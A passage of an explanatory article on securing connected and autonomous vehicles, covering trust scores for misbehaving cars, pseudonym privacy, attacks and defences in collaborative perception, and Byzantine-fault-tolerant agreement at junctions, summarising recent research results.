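| What the attackers did | Attackers revoked | Honest cars revoked | Average time to revoke an attacker |
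|---|---|---|---|
| Hid severe hazards | 94.8% | 0.9% | 184 seconds |
| Also gave false ratings of other cars | 89.5% | 7.8% | 251 seconds |

An older method that weighs good ratings against bad ones did worse against the second group, revoking the credentials of 76.7% of attackers and 21.3% of honest cars. But even at IPEK's rate, 78 of every 1,000 honest cars would lose their credentials. IPEK is also slow. In the 251 seconds it takes on average, a car that broadcasts ten times a second sends about 2,500 messages. IPEK acts only after a car's score has been too low in three successive rounds. Acting after one round reduced the average time to 137 seconds, but 21.4% of honest cars then lost their credentials.

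IPEK fails when more than about a third of the cars are attackers who also give false ratings. When attackers nominally made up 35% or 40% of the cars, it revoked between 42% and 100% of the honest cars, depending on the attack, because attackers were often the majority of witnesses and made honest cars appear to be lying. Although one compromised car will never be a third of a city's traffic, it could be a third of the witnesses at a quiet junction at night, and with a Sybil attack it could be most of them. The simulation excluded Sybil attacks by assuming that every car has one fixed identity.

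### The insider who stays just above the threshold

An attacker who knows how low its trust score can fall before the authority revokes it can stop lying in time to avoid that. A follow-up paper, *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026), tested this strategy. The authority revoked cars whose score stayed below 0.35, and the attackers hid severe hazards only while their scores were at least 0.45. When a quarter of the cars were attackers and also gave false ratings, the F1 score for identifying attackers fell from 0.951 to 0.560.

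But the other cars didn't make more wrong decisions, because the attackers had to be honest most of the time to keep their trust scores up. In CREST, the study's new system, each car weighs a report by the sender's trust score and distance from the event, and by the report's age. If the evidence for and against a hazard is too evenly balanced, the car waits for more. Across all the attacks tested, cars using CREST made a wrong decision in 5.1% of the cases in which they had received any reports, compared with 10.6% and 16.2% for two earlier systems.

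CREST has a mathematical guarantee that a single report can shift the balance of evidence, which runs from −1 to 1, by no more than the report's weight. A car decides that a hazard is real if the balance is at least 0.1, and that it isn't if the balance is at most −0.1. Reversing a correct decision therefore takes false reports with a combined weight of at least 0.2. But an attacker with a trust score of 0.45 can send a fresh report from close to the event with a weight of almost 0.45, so the guarantee doesn't rule out one car reversing a narrow decision.

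Giving extra weight to nearby witnesses can also help attackers. When attackers hid a hazard and falsely claimed to be right beside it, cars using CREST failed to avoid 12.7% of real hazards, compared with 11.6% for an older system that ignores distance. When a quarter of the cars invented hazards, cars using CREST detoured around a harmless spot in 14.8% of encounters, compared with about 25% for the two earlier systems.

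Average error rates may also be the wrong way to measure the threat from an attacker with a single goal. A car meant to send one ambulance into the blocked passage can send accurate messages for a year before sending a false one. Shahariar and Phillips (2025), in *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management*, point out that a trustworthy vehicle won't necessarily stay trustworthy. A trust score can make it harder for the car to deceive others a second time, but its good record makes the first false message more likely to be believed.

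### Privacy against accountability

Trust scores work only if others can recognise a car they have met before, but pseudonym certificates are meant to prevent this. If a car's pseudonym never changed, anyone with a few radio receivers could follow it from day to day. Yet others can't hold a car responsible for its messages if they can't connect them. Shahariar and Phillips list both privacy and non-repudiation (a sender can't later deny having sent a message) among the requirements for vehicle networks.

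If every car changes its pseudonym every five minutes and gets a new trust score each time, an insider can send false messages for five minutes and then start again with a clean score. If IPEK took its average of 251 seconds to revoke the old pseudonym, the attacker would lose only the last 49 seconds of its use. If the score carries over instead, something has to link the new pseudonym to the old one, and a listener may be able to use that link to track the car.

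A car that holds many valid pseudonym certificates can keep changing them without contacting the issuer, but an attacker who controls the car can use them all to pose as many vehicles at once, which is called a Sybil attack. If each certificate is valid for a different short period, the car can pose as only one vehicle at a time. It then needs an accurate clock and regular supplies of new certificates, or other cars will reject its certificates as expired.

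A common compromise hides a car's identity from other road users but lets an authority uncover it when there is enough evidence of misbehaviour. The authority can then revoke all of the car's pseudonyms together. To prevent the authority from tracking people, the system can divide the necessary records between organisations so that none can identify a car alone. This protects privacy better than a single database, but it adds steps to a process that already takes minutes.

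Changing pseudonyms doesn't guarantee privacy either. If the only car on a quiet street stops broadcasting under one pseudonym and starts again 1.4 metres further on under another, a listener can easily tell it is the same car. Changing pseudonyms works better in dense traffic, or if the car stays silent for a while, but other cars can't receive its warnings during the silence.

Robotaxis might need less of this protection than private cars. They belong to companies and carry different passengers all day, so a fixed identity would reveal less about any one person. It would also make it easy to tell which company's car had sent false messages. But someone who saw a passenger get in could follow the car's broadcasts to find out where the passenger went.

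## Can cars safely rely on what other cars see?

Suppose a pedestrian is about to step into the street from behind a parked van. An approaching robotaxi can't detect her, and she has no radio to announce her position. A car coming the other way has a clear view of her. If that car shares what its sensors detect, the robotaxi can slow down before she appears. Engineers use the term collaborative perception for combining sensor data from several vehicles into one picture of the road.

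The data that help most are also the hardest to check, as with V2X messages about hidden cars, and an insider can exploit this. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the problem "verification asymmetry" in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*.

### Three ways to combine sensor data

Most research on collaborative perception uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In early fusion, each car sends its raw measurements, and the receiver merges them with its own before looking for objects. In intermediate fusion, each car runs the first part of a neural network on its measurements and sends the resulting features, a grid of numbers that describes the road from above. In late fusion, each car sends a finished list of detected objects. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues,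 2026) notes that American and European standards already define messages for such lists.

These methods need very different amounts of bandwidth. A lidar that measures 64,000 points per sweep, ten times a second, produces about 10 megabytes of raw data a second if each point takes four 4-byte numbers. Sending a list of 20 vehicles at the same rate, with eight 4-byte numbers per vehicle, takes 6.4 kilobytes a second, which is 1,600 times less. Features fall between the two only if cars compress them or send a selection, though researchers usually describe them as a compromise. A grid of 704 by 200 cells with 64 numbers in each, a size used in recent research, would take 36 megabytes per sweep uncompressed, compared with about 1 megabyte for the raw data.

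Researchers measure accuracy as average precision, which rises towards 100% as the software finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the same team compared late fusion, where cars share finished lists of objects, with intermediate fusion, where they share features. The two scored about the same when they used the same detection software.

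Each method's vulnerability depends on whether the attacker wants to add an object or hide one. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) simulated both attacks in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, with one attacker among three to five cars. In late fusion, the attacker can invent a car by adding one to its list. Leaving a real car off the list almost never hides it, because honest cars still report it. In the other two methods, the receiver merges all the data before it looks for objects, so false data can outweigh true data.

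| What cars share | Data sent by each car | Average precision | Invented car appears | Real car disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw measurements | 10 MB/s in the example | Keeps the most detail, but sensitive to delays and position errors | 86% of attempts | 87% |
| Learned features | Depends on compression | 84.7% to 88.6% | 90% | 99% |
| Finished detections | 6.4 kB/s in the example | 85.8% | 99% | 0.3% |

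### From invented cars to displaced ones

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, Zhang and colleagues also took recordings from three real cars at Mcity, a mock city for testing vehicles, and fed them to Apollo, Baidu's driving software. In one scene, the attacker added a fake car whose path crossed that of a car turning right. The fake car appeared in 76% of frames (single lidar sweeps) over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to let it pass. In another scene, a parked car was about to join the traffic, and the attacker hid an approaching car from it for 45 frames. The approaching car reappeared too late, and Apollo reported a collision.

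The researchers also built a defence called CAD, in which each car shares a map of which parts of the road are free, occupied or out of its view. CAD raises an alarm if two maps contradict each other, or if the combined picture contains a car where the maps show free road. Zhang and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 91.5% in simulation, with 3% false positives, but their results for the individual attacks range from 81% to 84%. CAD also raised more false alarms about pedestrians than about cars, because pedestrians take up so little space that small errors in the maps can look like an attack.

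CAD works only if at least one honest car can see the disputed spot. In the simulations, honest cars' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. On a street with fewer cars, they would cover less.

Later attacks avoid contradicting what honest cars can see. Pretend Benign (Lin and colleagues, 2025) matches the victim's sensor data where the sensors work well and adds or hides objects elsewhere. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attack timed and positioned so that fake objects stay believable from one frame to the next. But an object in a blind spot is often too far away to affect how the victim drives. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) gives an example in which the nearest error was more than 20 metres from the victim. The paper's own attack slightly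 shifts the apparent position of a real car that is close to the victim and in plain view.

### Why half a metre matters

Suppose an attacker makes a car driving beside a robotaxi appear half a metre closer to the robotaxi than it is. If the car is four metres long, its false position covers only 0.5 × 4 = 2 m² of road that honest cars mark as free. An invented car of the same length and 1.8 metres wide would cover about 7 m². In an example from Zhang and colleagues, CAD ignores conflicts smaller than about 2.7 m², since honest maps never match perfectly. With that threshold, it would miss the shifted car. Defences that compare whole feature grids also miss the shift, because it changes only about 50 of 140,000 cells. In one such defence, LUCIA, the attacker's average trust score fell only from 0.509 to 0.494.

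A half-metre error in one frame would hardly affect how the robotaxi drives. But the robotaxi's software also tracks each car from frame to frame to estimate its speed and direction and predict where it will go. If the neighbouring car appears to move half a metre sideways in 0.3 seconds, it appears to be moving sideways at 1.7 m/s. At that speed it would move 3.3 metres in the next two seconds, about the width of a lane. Tracking software smooths out part of this false movement, but the robotaxi may still brake for a lane change that isn't happening. The attacker can also make a car that partly blocks the lane appear to be out of the way.

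### What the May 2026 study found

The attacker in this study controls one participating car and knows the perception software, which is realistic if all participants run the same program. It doesn't know what the other cars are detecting at that moment, or how the victim tracks cars or plans its driving. Some tests did give it access to the victim's prediction software.

Zhang and colleagues tested three methods of combining features (AttFusion, V2VNet and CoBEVT) on OPV2V, a simulated dataset. They also tested AttFusion on V2X-Real, which contains recordings from real vehicles and roadside sensors. In 500 single-frame tests, the attacker tried to shift a car's detected position by between half a metre and two metres. An attempt succeeded if the overlap between the detected and intended positions was more than half of the total area they covered.

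In another 147 tests, the attacker shifted a car by at most half a metre in each of three frames. The researchers counted a scene as dangerous if the victim's software then predicted that the other car would come within three metres. They set every defence to flag 5% of honest data, so a detection rate near 5% is no better than chance.

| Method and data | Single-frame success | Dangerous scenes, prediction software known | Dangerous scenes, prediction software unknown | Detected by best earlier defence | Detected by PoseGuard |
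|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 75% | 25% | 50% | 11% | 80% |
| V2VNet, simulated | 94% | 46% | 38% | 8% | 58% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 93% | 38% | 46% | 7% | 77% |
| AttFusion, real recordings | 76% | 11% | 9% | 6% | 49% |

The last two columns cover the three-frame attacks in which the attacker knew the prediction software. CAD detected 47% to 73% of attacks in the simulated single-frame tests, where shifts were larger, but only 4.6% of shifts below half a metre. Keeping the prediction software secret gave little protection, since attacks designed for one program also worked on another. Using different perception software in each car didn't help much either, as the attacker still succeeded in 87.5% of frames in a separate test.

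Around 10% of scenes in the real recordings were dangerous, a much lower share than in simulation. The simulated share may also overstate the risk, because the researchers picked scenes in which another car was already close, and all 102 scenes came from only 13 driving scenarios.

Recordings can't show how a victim would react, so the researchers also ran the attack in CARLA, a driving simulator. In 9 of 12 runs, the victim braked on a clear road because a car in the next lane appeared to be moving into its lane. It slowed by an average of 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. In another ten runs, the attacker made a stopped car that partly blocked the lane appear to be outside it. The victim braked too late in four of these runs, and the paper shows two collisions, at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h. Only the victim and the attacker shared data in these runs, so no honest third car could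 contradict the false position.

The researchers' own defence, PoseGuard, checks individual objects. It first selects those that could affect the car's path, then those whose shared position differs from what the car detects by itself. It compares the cars' features only in the small area around each selected object, where a false shift stands out clearly. PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 CARLA runs, but it mainly detects the unusually large numbers the attacker uses to outweigh honest cars. A patient attacker might well keep its numbers normal, accepting a lower success rate to avoid detection. This reduced the attack's single-frame success rate in simulation to between 42% and 68%, but it also reduced PoseGuard's detection rate to between 9% and 15%.

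### What other defences miss

Some defences sample groups of partners until they find one whose data agrees with the car's own. ROBOSAC combines data from a random group of partners and accepts the group if the resulting set of objects is similar enough to what the car detects alone. This works against an attacker who corrupts the whole picture, but not against one who changes a single object. If the car detects 20 real objects and the attacker adds a fake one, the two sets still have 20 of 21 objects in common. When Liu and colleagues tested ROBOSAC against attackers who changed one to three objects, it rejected them less than 6% of the time.

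ROBOSAC also relies on the car's own data, which an attacker could corrupt by deceiving its lidar. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing each frame with the last one that passed the check. Its method randomly divides all the cars, including the receiver, into two groups and tests each group's combined picture. Unattacked pictures from consecutive frames had a similarity of about 0.8, while attacked ones rarely exceeded 0.3. If *k* cars supply false data, a group has about a 1/2^*k* chance of containing none of them. So if a quarter of the groups pass, two cars are probably supplying false data, likely the ones whose groups keep failing.

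The method needs only about 2.5 tests per frame, however many cars take part, and it restored precision to 79–87% of its level before the attack. But it assumes the first frame is correct, and it would probably miss a half-metre shift, which barely changes the similarity between frames.

Trust weighting gives less influence to partners with low trust scores. One such defence, MATE, combines a partner's record on all objects into one score, so many true reports can offset a false one. In Liu and colleagues' tests with finished detections, MATE flagged only 11% of attackers who invented a single car, and 10% of honest cars. Their new method, SABER, keeps a separate score for each suspicious object and uses the lowest score to limit trust in the partner. It flagged all of these attackers and 5.6% of honest cars. When attackers hid a car instead, SABER caught 90% of them and MATE caught 97%,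 but MATE flagged about four times as many honest cars as SABER did.

An attack that lasts only one or two frames can end before SABER reacts. An attacker can also try to evade SABER by spreading false data over several objects. If only one honest car sees the disputed spot, SABER may be unable to tell which car is sending false data.

Lin and colleagues propose STTrust, which checks each partner's data against earlier frames as well as the receiver's own view. In the main test on OPV2V, where the victim combined features with V2VNet, STTrust recovered 88% to 97% of the precision lost to Pretend Benign and two newer versions that don't require knowledge of the victim's software. When the victim used another fusion method, F-Cooper, STTrust recovered only 62% to 68% of the loss from one of the newer versions. On another simulated dataset, again with V2VNet, it recovered 43% to 85% across the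 three attacks. STTrust accepts a new partner only after five consistent frames, so a car that has just come into range can't give an immediate warning about the pedestrian behind the van.

### When the attackers outnumber the honest cars

Defences that compare partners with one another can fail when several partners lie. *GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested up to four attackers using Pretend Benign. The cars shared only the features that seemed most useful to the receiver, which saves bandwidth but can prioritise false features that look important. Average precision was 91% without an attack.

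| Defence | One attacker | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 22% | 17% | 9% |
| ROBOSAC | 49% | 75% | 66% | 50% |
| LUCIA | 85% | 25% | 13% | 11% |
| GLST | 82% | 79% | 67% | 67% |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but nearly useless against two. It assigns more trust to cars whose features resemble those of the others, and the attackers' false features resembled each other. The attackers worked out these features separately, but used the same method with the same aim. Attackers who coordinated might do more damage.

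GLST, the researchers' own defence, also compares features in small, uncertain areas and checks whether their overall pattern fits what the receiver detects. This gives the receiver's own data more weight, which helps when most of its partners are lying. No OPV2V scene has more than seven cars, so four attackers are always a majority. But GLST's success may depend on how the cars combine their data. When Lin and colleagues tested it with another fusion method on the same dataset, it recovered only 17% to 23% of the precision lost to a single attacker.

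### How an honest car can look guilty

An outsider can turn these defences against honest cars without sending any data. Liu and colleagues designed objects that lidar software detects as a vehicle from some directions but misses from others. If such an object stands by the road, honest cars may send conflicting reports, and a defence may flag the car that misses it. In simulation, MATE flagged the targeted car in up to 88% of scenes, compared with 13% when an ordinary vehicle stood in the same place. Simplified full-size prototypes had the intended effect on a real lidar. To design the object, the attacker has to know the perception software and the defence in detail, but doesn't need to break into a car.

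The defences that reacted most strongly to an error about one object were generally the easiest to mislead. ROBOSAC mostly resisted the attack because it reacts weakly to such errors, which is also why it misses a single invented car. The researchers propose that each car mark the places where its own perception is uncertain, so that other cars don't trust it less for errors there. This reduced the attack's success by 35% to 100%, but a compromised car could use the same marks to withhold data without losing trust.

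### The false-alarm problem

At ten frames a second, a car checks each object it monitors 36,000 times an hour. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it would raise 1,800 false flags an hour for each object.

One remedy is to act only after five flags in a row. If the errors were independent, the probability of five consecutive false flags would be 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. There would then be about 0.01 false alarms an hour, or one every four days.

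But errors in consecutive frames are not independent. If a bush hides half of a parked car in one frame, it probably hides it in the next frame too. Suppose the overall rate is still 5%, but a frame that follows a false flag has an 80% chance of being falsely flagged too. A new run of false flags then starts in 1% of frames, or 360 times an hour. The chance that a run lasts at least five frames is 0.8⁴, or 41%, so the car has about 147 false alarms an hour instead of 0.01. The true figure depends on how long honest errors last. In their work on SABER, Liu and colleagues found that most were short, which is encouraging.

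Waiting for five flags also takes half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels seven metres. The three-frame attack in the May 2026 study would be over by then. A longer attack could also go undetected. If a defence has an independent 80% chance of flagging each attacked frame, it has only a 33% chance of flagging any particular five in a row.

Checking fewer objects helps more. PoseGuard ignores objects that can't affect the car's path, and SABER ignores distant ones, because most honest errors in its developers' data involved objects more than 50 metres away. The response can also depend on the strength of the evidence. After one flag, a car could use its own measurement of that object instead of the shared one, which loses little if the car has a clear view. Reporting the partner to an authority should require much more evidence.

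### When a car's own sensors should prevail

False data from a partner can do much more harm than honest data does good. In Lin and colleagues' main simulated test, the receiver's average precision was 91% when it used data from all its partners and all were honest, 89% when it excluded one partner, and 53% when it used false data from that partner. Including the partner therefore gains 2 percentage points if it is honest and loses 36 if it lies. By this measure, using the partner's data is worthwhile only if the chance that it is lying is below 2/(2 + 36), or about 5%.

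That limit depends heavily on what the partner can see. When Liu and colleagues tested what happens if honest cars lose trust, excluding one partner from every frame lowered the receiver's score by 5 to 11 points. If lies did the same harm as before, a gain of 11 points would make sharing worthwhile as long as the chance that the partner was lying was no more than 23%. But Lin and colleagues' figures show no benefit from sharing in V2V4Real, a dataset recorded with two real cars. The receiver scored 53% with an honest partner and 55% without it.

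Average precision is also a poor measure of what matters most on the street, because it counts a distant parked car as much as one about to cross the robotaxi's path. OPV2V also originally contained no pedestrians. A partner that adds almost nothing to average precision could still be the only one that sees the pedestrian behind the van.

A car should therefore trust its own sensors about anything they can see clearly. This would defeat most attacks that shift a nearby car's apparent position, because the victim can measure that position itself. CAD already prioritizes the receiver's own map unless there are signs that someone has spoofed its sensors. Zhang and colleagues consider going further and discarding shared data wherever a car's own sensing is good enough, but they caution that there is no reliable way yet to do this without also losing data about hidden objects.

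Where the robotaxi can't see, shared data should be able to make it more careful but not less. If another car reports a pedestrian behind the van, the robotaxi should slow down. If another car reports that the space is empty, the robotaxi should still pass as slowly as it would have without the report. A false report could then delay the robotaxi but couldn't make it take a risk. Slowing from 30 to 15 km/h over 40 metres of street adds about five seconds. It also shortens the stopping distance from 13 metres to 4, assuming a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s².

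An attacker could still slow traffic on the whole street by constantly reporting pedestrians who aren't there. Cars could ignore a partner's warnings after passing several of the reported places and finding nobody, but they would have to allow for real pedestrians who had walked away.

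## Can honest cars agree on a plan when some cars lie?

Cars that know what is on the road still have to agree who goes first. Suppose four robotaxis reach the junction at about the same time and exchange messages to settle on one crossing order. If one tells both the car on its left and the car on its right "you go first", both may set off. A car that does this has a Byzantine fault, meaning it may behave arbitrarily, including telling different things to different peers.

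The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which addresses how computers can keep working when some components send conflicting information. It describes the components as generals, some of them traitors, who communicate by messenger. At the junction, one car proposes an order to the others. All honest cars must adopt the same order, and if the proposer is honest, it must be the order the proposer sent.

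### Why three cars are not enough

Suppose car A decides who goes first, and cars B and C tell each other what A told them. The messages have no signatures, so a car can lie about what another car said. A tells B to go first, but C tells B that A told C to go first.

B can't tell whether A or C is lying. If A is honest, C invented its report, and B has to follow A and go. If A is lying and C is honest, B receives the same messages, so it goes then too. By the same reasoning, C has to go whenever A tells it to. A can therefore send both honest cars into the junction at once by lying.

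With a fourth car, D, the honest cars can decide by majority. B, C and D tell each other what A told them, and each uses the version it has received most often. If D is the liar, B and C each have two true versions and one false one, so they use the true one. If A is the liar, the three honest cars all have the same three versions, so they reach the same result. If all three versions differ, they use a default they agreed on in advance, such as giving way to the right.

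In general, *n* cars can tolerate *f* liars only if

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1,

so four cars can tolerate one liar and seven can tolerate two. To see why six cars can't tolerate two, imagine that they could. Three cars could then tolerate one liar if each ran the programs of two of the six, because a single lying car would control only two programs. But three cars can't tolerate one liar, so six can't tolerate two.

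Lamport and colleagues also give a procedure that works whenever there are enough cars, but it requires many messages. To tolerate two liars, the cars need three rounds of messages, because they also have to pass on what others claim to have heard. With seven cars, spreading one car's proposal takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages. If all seven have to share something, such as their arrival times, the total is 1,092.

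### Signatures, broadcasts and delays

V2X messages carry signatures, which make the problem easier because C can no longer misquote A. If A signs two contradictory proposals, B and C forward them to each other, discover the lie and use the default. Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures, honest cars can agree on what a proposer said no matter how many of the others lie. But if the cars then vote on the plan, honest cars still have to be in the majority, because the liars also vote.

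Signatures also exclude outsiders, though an insider would still pass this check. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) reports stress tests of a protocol for keeping aircraft apart. In one test with forged messages, aircraft using authentication rejected all 166,744 invalid messages. Without authentication, they accepted 163,874.

Radio also helps because, if every car hears every broadcast, a liar can't privately tell two neighbours different things. *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) credits Rabin and Ben-Or with showing that 2*f* + 1 participants are then enough to tolerate *f* liars, so five cars can tolerate two. If some cars are out of range of others, each car needs at least 2*f* neighbours, and the network must stay connected after losing any ⌊3*f*/2⌋ cars (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down), according to *Exact Byzantine Consensus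 on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (2019). For two liars, that means each car needs four neighbours and the network must stay connected after losing any three cars.

Real broadcasts are less reliable than this. Lamport and colleagues warn that even on a shared wire, a faulty device can send a borderline signal that some receivers read as 0 and others as 1. On the street, a weak transmission could reach B but not C, which is behind a van.

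All these results assume that messages arrive within a known time and that the cars' clocks roughly agree. Otherwise a car can't tell when to stop waiting. Let *μ* be the longest time a message can take and *τ* the largest difference between two honest clocks. In the procedure with signatures, a car has to wait (*f* + 1)(*μ* + *τ*) to tolerate *f* liars. If messages take up to 100 milliseconds and the clocks agree closely, the wait for two liars is about 300 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres.

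If message delays have no limit, a car can't tell whether a neighbour has stopped sending or its message is late. Whatever time-out the cars choose, a message may reach one car just before it expires and another just after. No procedure with fixed rules can then guarantee that the cars will ever decide, even if no car lies and the only possible fault is one car going silent.

Many practical protocols assume instead that delays may be long for a while but eventually return to normal. Honest cars then never adopt different plans, but they may have to wait. *Wireless Streamlet* (2026), which describes such a protocol for radio networks that lose packets, treats *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 as the standard requirement. With seven cars and two possible liars, a car can wait for only five answers, because the liars may never reply. If the two cars that haven't replied are honest but slow, two of the five answers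 may be lies, but the three honest answers still outnumber them. With six cars, it could wait for only four answers, and half of those might be lies.

| Conditions | Cars needed for *f* liars | For two liars |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages without signatures, known maximum delay | 3*f* + 1 | 7 |
| Every car hears every broadcast, known maximum delay | 2*f* + 1 | 5 |
| Signatures, known maximum delay, decision by vote | 2*f* + 1 | 5 |
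| Signatures, delays that are sometimes too long | 3*f* + 1 | 7 |

### Agreeing on a number

Sometimes the cars only need to agree on a number, such as a common speed past the roadworks. They can do this by repeatedly averaging their values with their neighbours', but a single liar can pull everyone's speed up or down. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a simple defence called resilient consensus, in which each car discards the most extreme reports before averaging.

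Suppose a car is driving at 10.4 metres per second and its neighbours report 10, 11, 10.5, 30 and 9.8. The plain average of all six values is 13.6. If the 30 is a lie, that average is faster than any speed an honest car reported. If the car expects at most one liar, it discards the highest value above its own (30) and the lowest value below its own (9.8). The average of the remaining four is 10.5.

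The car doesn't need to know who lied. With at most *f* liars, it discards up to *f* values on each side, so any false value that remains must fall between honest ones, and the result always stays within the range of the honest cars' starting values. But the car has to choose *f* in advance. If it expected three liars in this example, it would discard all five reports and never change its speed. If it expected one liar but two neighbours falsely reported 30, one of those reports would remain.

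In a simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues, one of 14 participants was malicious. With plain averaging, it pulled the others outside their original range and kept them from agreeing, but resilient consensus prevented both. However, the researchers note that a liar could still influence the result by picking a value within the range and repeating it until the others agree on it. If the honest cars started between 9.8 and 11, a liar that kept reporting 11 might bring them all to that value.

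### When enough cars can hear one another

Discarding extremes can also prevent agreement among honest cars. Suppose four cars are on each side of the roadworks, one group driving at 10 metres per second and the other at 12. Each car receives reports from everyone in its own group and two cars in the other. If it is designed to tolerate up to two liars, it discards both reports from the other group, so neither group ever changes its speed, even if nobody is lying.

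The network therefore has to be robust, which means that however we pick two separate groups, enough cars in them hear enough cars outside their own group. To state this exactly, let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be any two groups with no car in common. Let *X*₁ be the cars in *S*₁ that hear at least *r* cars outside *S*₁, and define *X*₂ in the same way. The network is (*r*, *s*)-robust if at least one of these holds for every possible choice of groups:

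|*X*₁| = |*S*₁|, or |*X*₂| = |*S*₂|, or |*X*₁| + |*X*₂| ≥ *s*,

where the bars mean the number of cars in a group. If each liar sends the same value to all its neighbours, LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the method works for every set of starting values exactly when the network is (*f* + 1, *f* + 1)-robust. In the example with two groups, *r* would have to be 3, but no car hears more than two cars outside its group.

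If lying cars can send different values to different neighbours, the honest cars must meet the condition among themselves. For any two separate groups of honest cars, at least one car in those groups must hear from *f* + 1 honest cars outside its own group.

Checking robustness is hard because the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of robots. In *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks*, Lee and Panagou (2025) replace the robustness check with a stricter condition that each robot can check for itself. Agreement is guaranteed if every honest robot always has at least *f* + ⌊*n*/2⌋ neighbours. They simulated *n* = 11 robots, *f* = 2 of them malicious, so each honest robot needed 2 + 5 = 7 neighbours. The robots had goals in four different directions, but their controllers kept them close enough together to maintain seven neighbours each. The honest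 robots reached agreement without collisions, even when the malicious ones lied about how well connected they were.

*Building Resilience and Safety in Autonomous, Networked Teams* (Automotive Research Center, 2020) describes field tests in which seven ground robots kept formation although one of them was malicious.

A robotaxi can't use these robots' strategy, because it has to go where its passenger wants instead of staying near seven neighbours. Lee and Panagou also assume that malicious robots lie only in their messages and otherwise move like honest ones, but a compromised car could brake or block the road.

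### Do the assumptions hold on a street?

The mathematics starts with a known set of participants, but cars keep entering and leaving radio range, so they have to agree on who can vote before they vote. Changing links between participants are less of a problem for resilient consensus. LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links in nine out of every ten rounds of their simulation, and the honest participants still agreed, though more slowly. But their theorem guarantees only that the values keep getting closer, not that they agree by a deadline, and the simulation kept the same participants throughout.

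A Sybil attack, in which one car poses as several, makes counting participants even harder. *Agentic-SecPBFT* (2026) calls this a gap between cryptographic identities and physical entities. If one car poses as four at a junction with three honest cars, the group appears to have seven members, enough to tolerate two liars, but the attacker controls four of the seven votes.

The limit on the number of liars also assumes that faults don't affect too many cars at once. This is doubtful when cars share software, because a common-cause failure can make a whole fleet faulty. On the street with three companies, suppose each owns a third of the cars at the junction. The rule *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 requires fewer than a third of the cars to be faulty, so a bad update to one company's fleet can exceed the limit. Giving each company a single vote doesn't help, because three participants can't tolerate one liar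 without signatures. With signatures and a known maximum delay, the other two companies' cars could still outvote the faulty fleet.

Voting is also less reliable when honest cars tend to make the same mistakes. *RUBICONe* (Hu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a car asks others to vote on whether it can safely change lanes. In its model, if each car independently judges the situation correctly 90% of the time, a majority of five is right 99.1% of the time. But if all five run the same software and always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 90% of the time.

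They also ran the system on six real radios. Adding voters generally improved the decision, but helped less when the signal was poor. At low signal strength, a group of six lost members more sharply than a group of four. RUBICONe assumes that no car joins or leaves during a vote, which should take less than 100 milliseconds. It can handle cars that stop responding, but defences against cars that lie remain future work.

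Cars have little time to agree on a plan, even when their messages arrive. In one typical case calculated in *On the Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant Consensus for Blockchain among Connected Vehicles* (2022), most agreements would take 500 milliseconds if cars broadcast every 100 milliseconds, and one second if they broadcast every 200. Agreement took longer when more participants were faulty.

Simpler agreements between two honest cars can also fail. In *When Cooperation Should End*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) simulated motorway traffic in which one car asks another to open a gap, following guidelines from the standards body SAE. The car repeats its request every 100 milliseconds and gives up after a second without an answer. Even after the other car accepts, a change in the traffic can make the manoeuvre pointless. Allowing the first car to cancel halved the average time cars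 spent in agreements that failed. *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (2026) adds that negotiations can fail because messages get lost or the other car is already busy with another agreement.

Two-car agreements don't need a group vote, but an insider could promise the same gap to two other cars. The danger is similar to that of the contradictory crossing orders, unless those two cars hear both promises or detect each other in time.

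### Agreement is not truth

Suppose only one car can see into the narrow passage, and it falsely reports that the passage is empty. Even a perfect agreement protocol would ensure only that the honest cars all receive the same report, so they may all plan to drive in. Lamport and colleagues note that their procedures ensure only that all working computers use the same input, even if a faulty device supplied a meaningless one. They recommend several separate sources for important inputs, but that isn't possible here because no other car can see into the passage.

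Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that an attacker could mislead a team of drones with small, plausible lies when the drones divide up tasks or change plans. The drones' shared picture would gradually move away from reality, although every drone was working as designed. The paper offers no experiments, but a lying car that keeps reporting a speed of 11 metres per second would have a similar effect on a single number. Its report is never extreme enough to look suspicious, and the honest cars may all end up agreeing on it.

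Honest cars can also agree on an unfair order. Suppose seven cars from three companies vote, and five of them belong to two companies whose software always puts the third company's cars last. All the cars adopt the same order, so the protocol has worked, but the third company's passengers always wait longest.

A fixed rule would be fairer than a vote. If cars go in order of arrival, for example, a majority can't choose which cars go first. But the cars then have to agree on when each one arrived, and an insider can claim to have arrived earlier than it did. A sensor at the junction could check this, though everyone would have to trust whoever runs it.

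### Giving each car a veto

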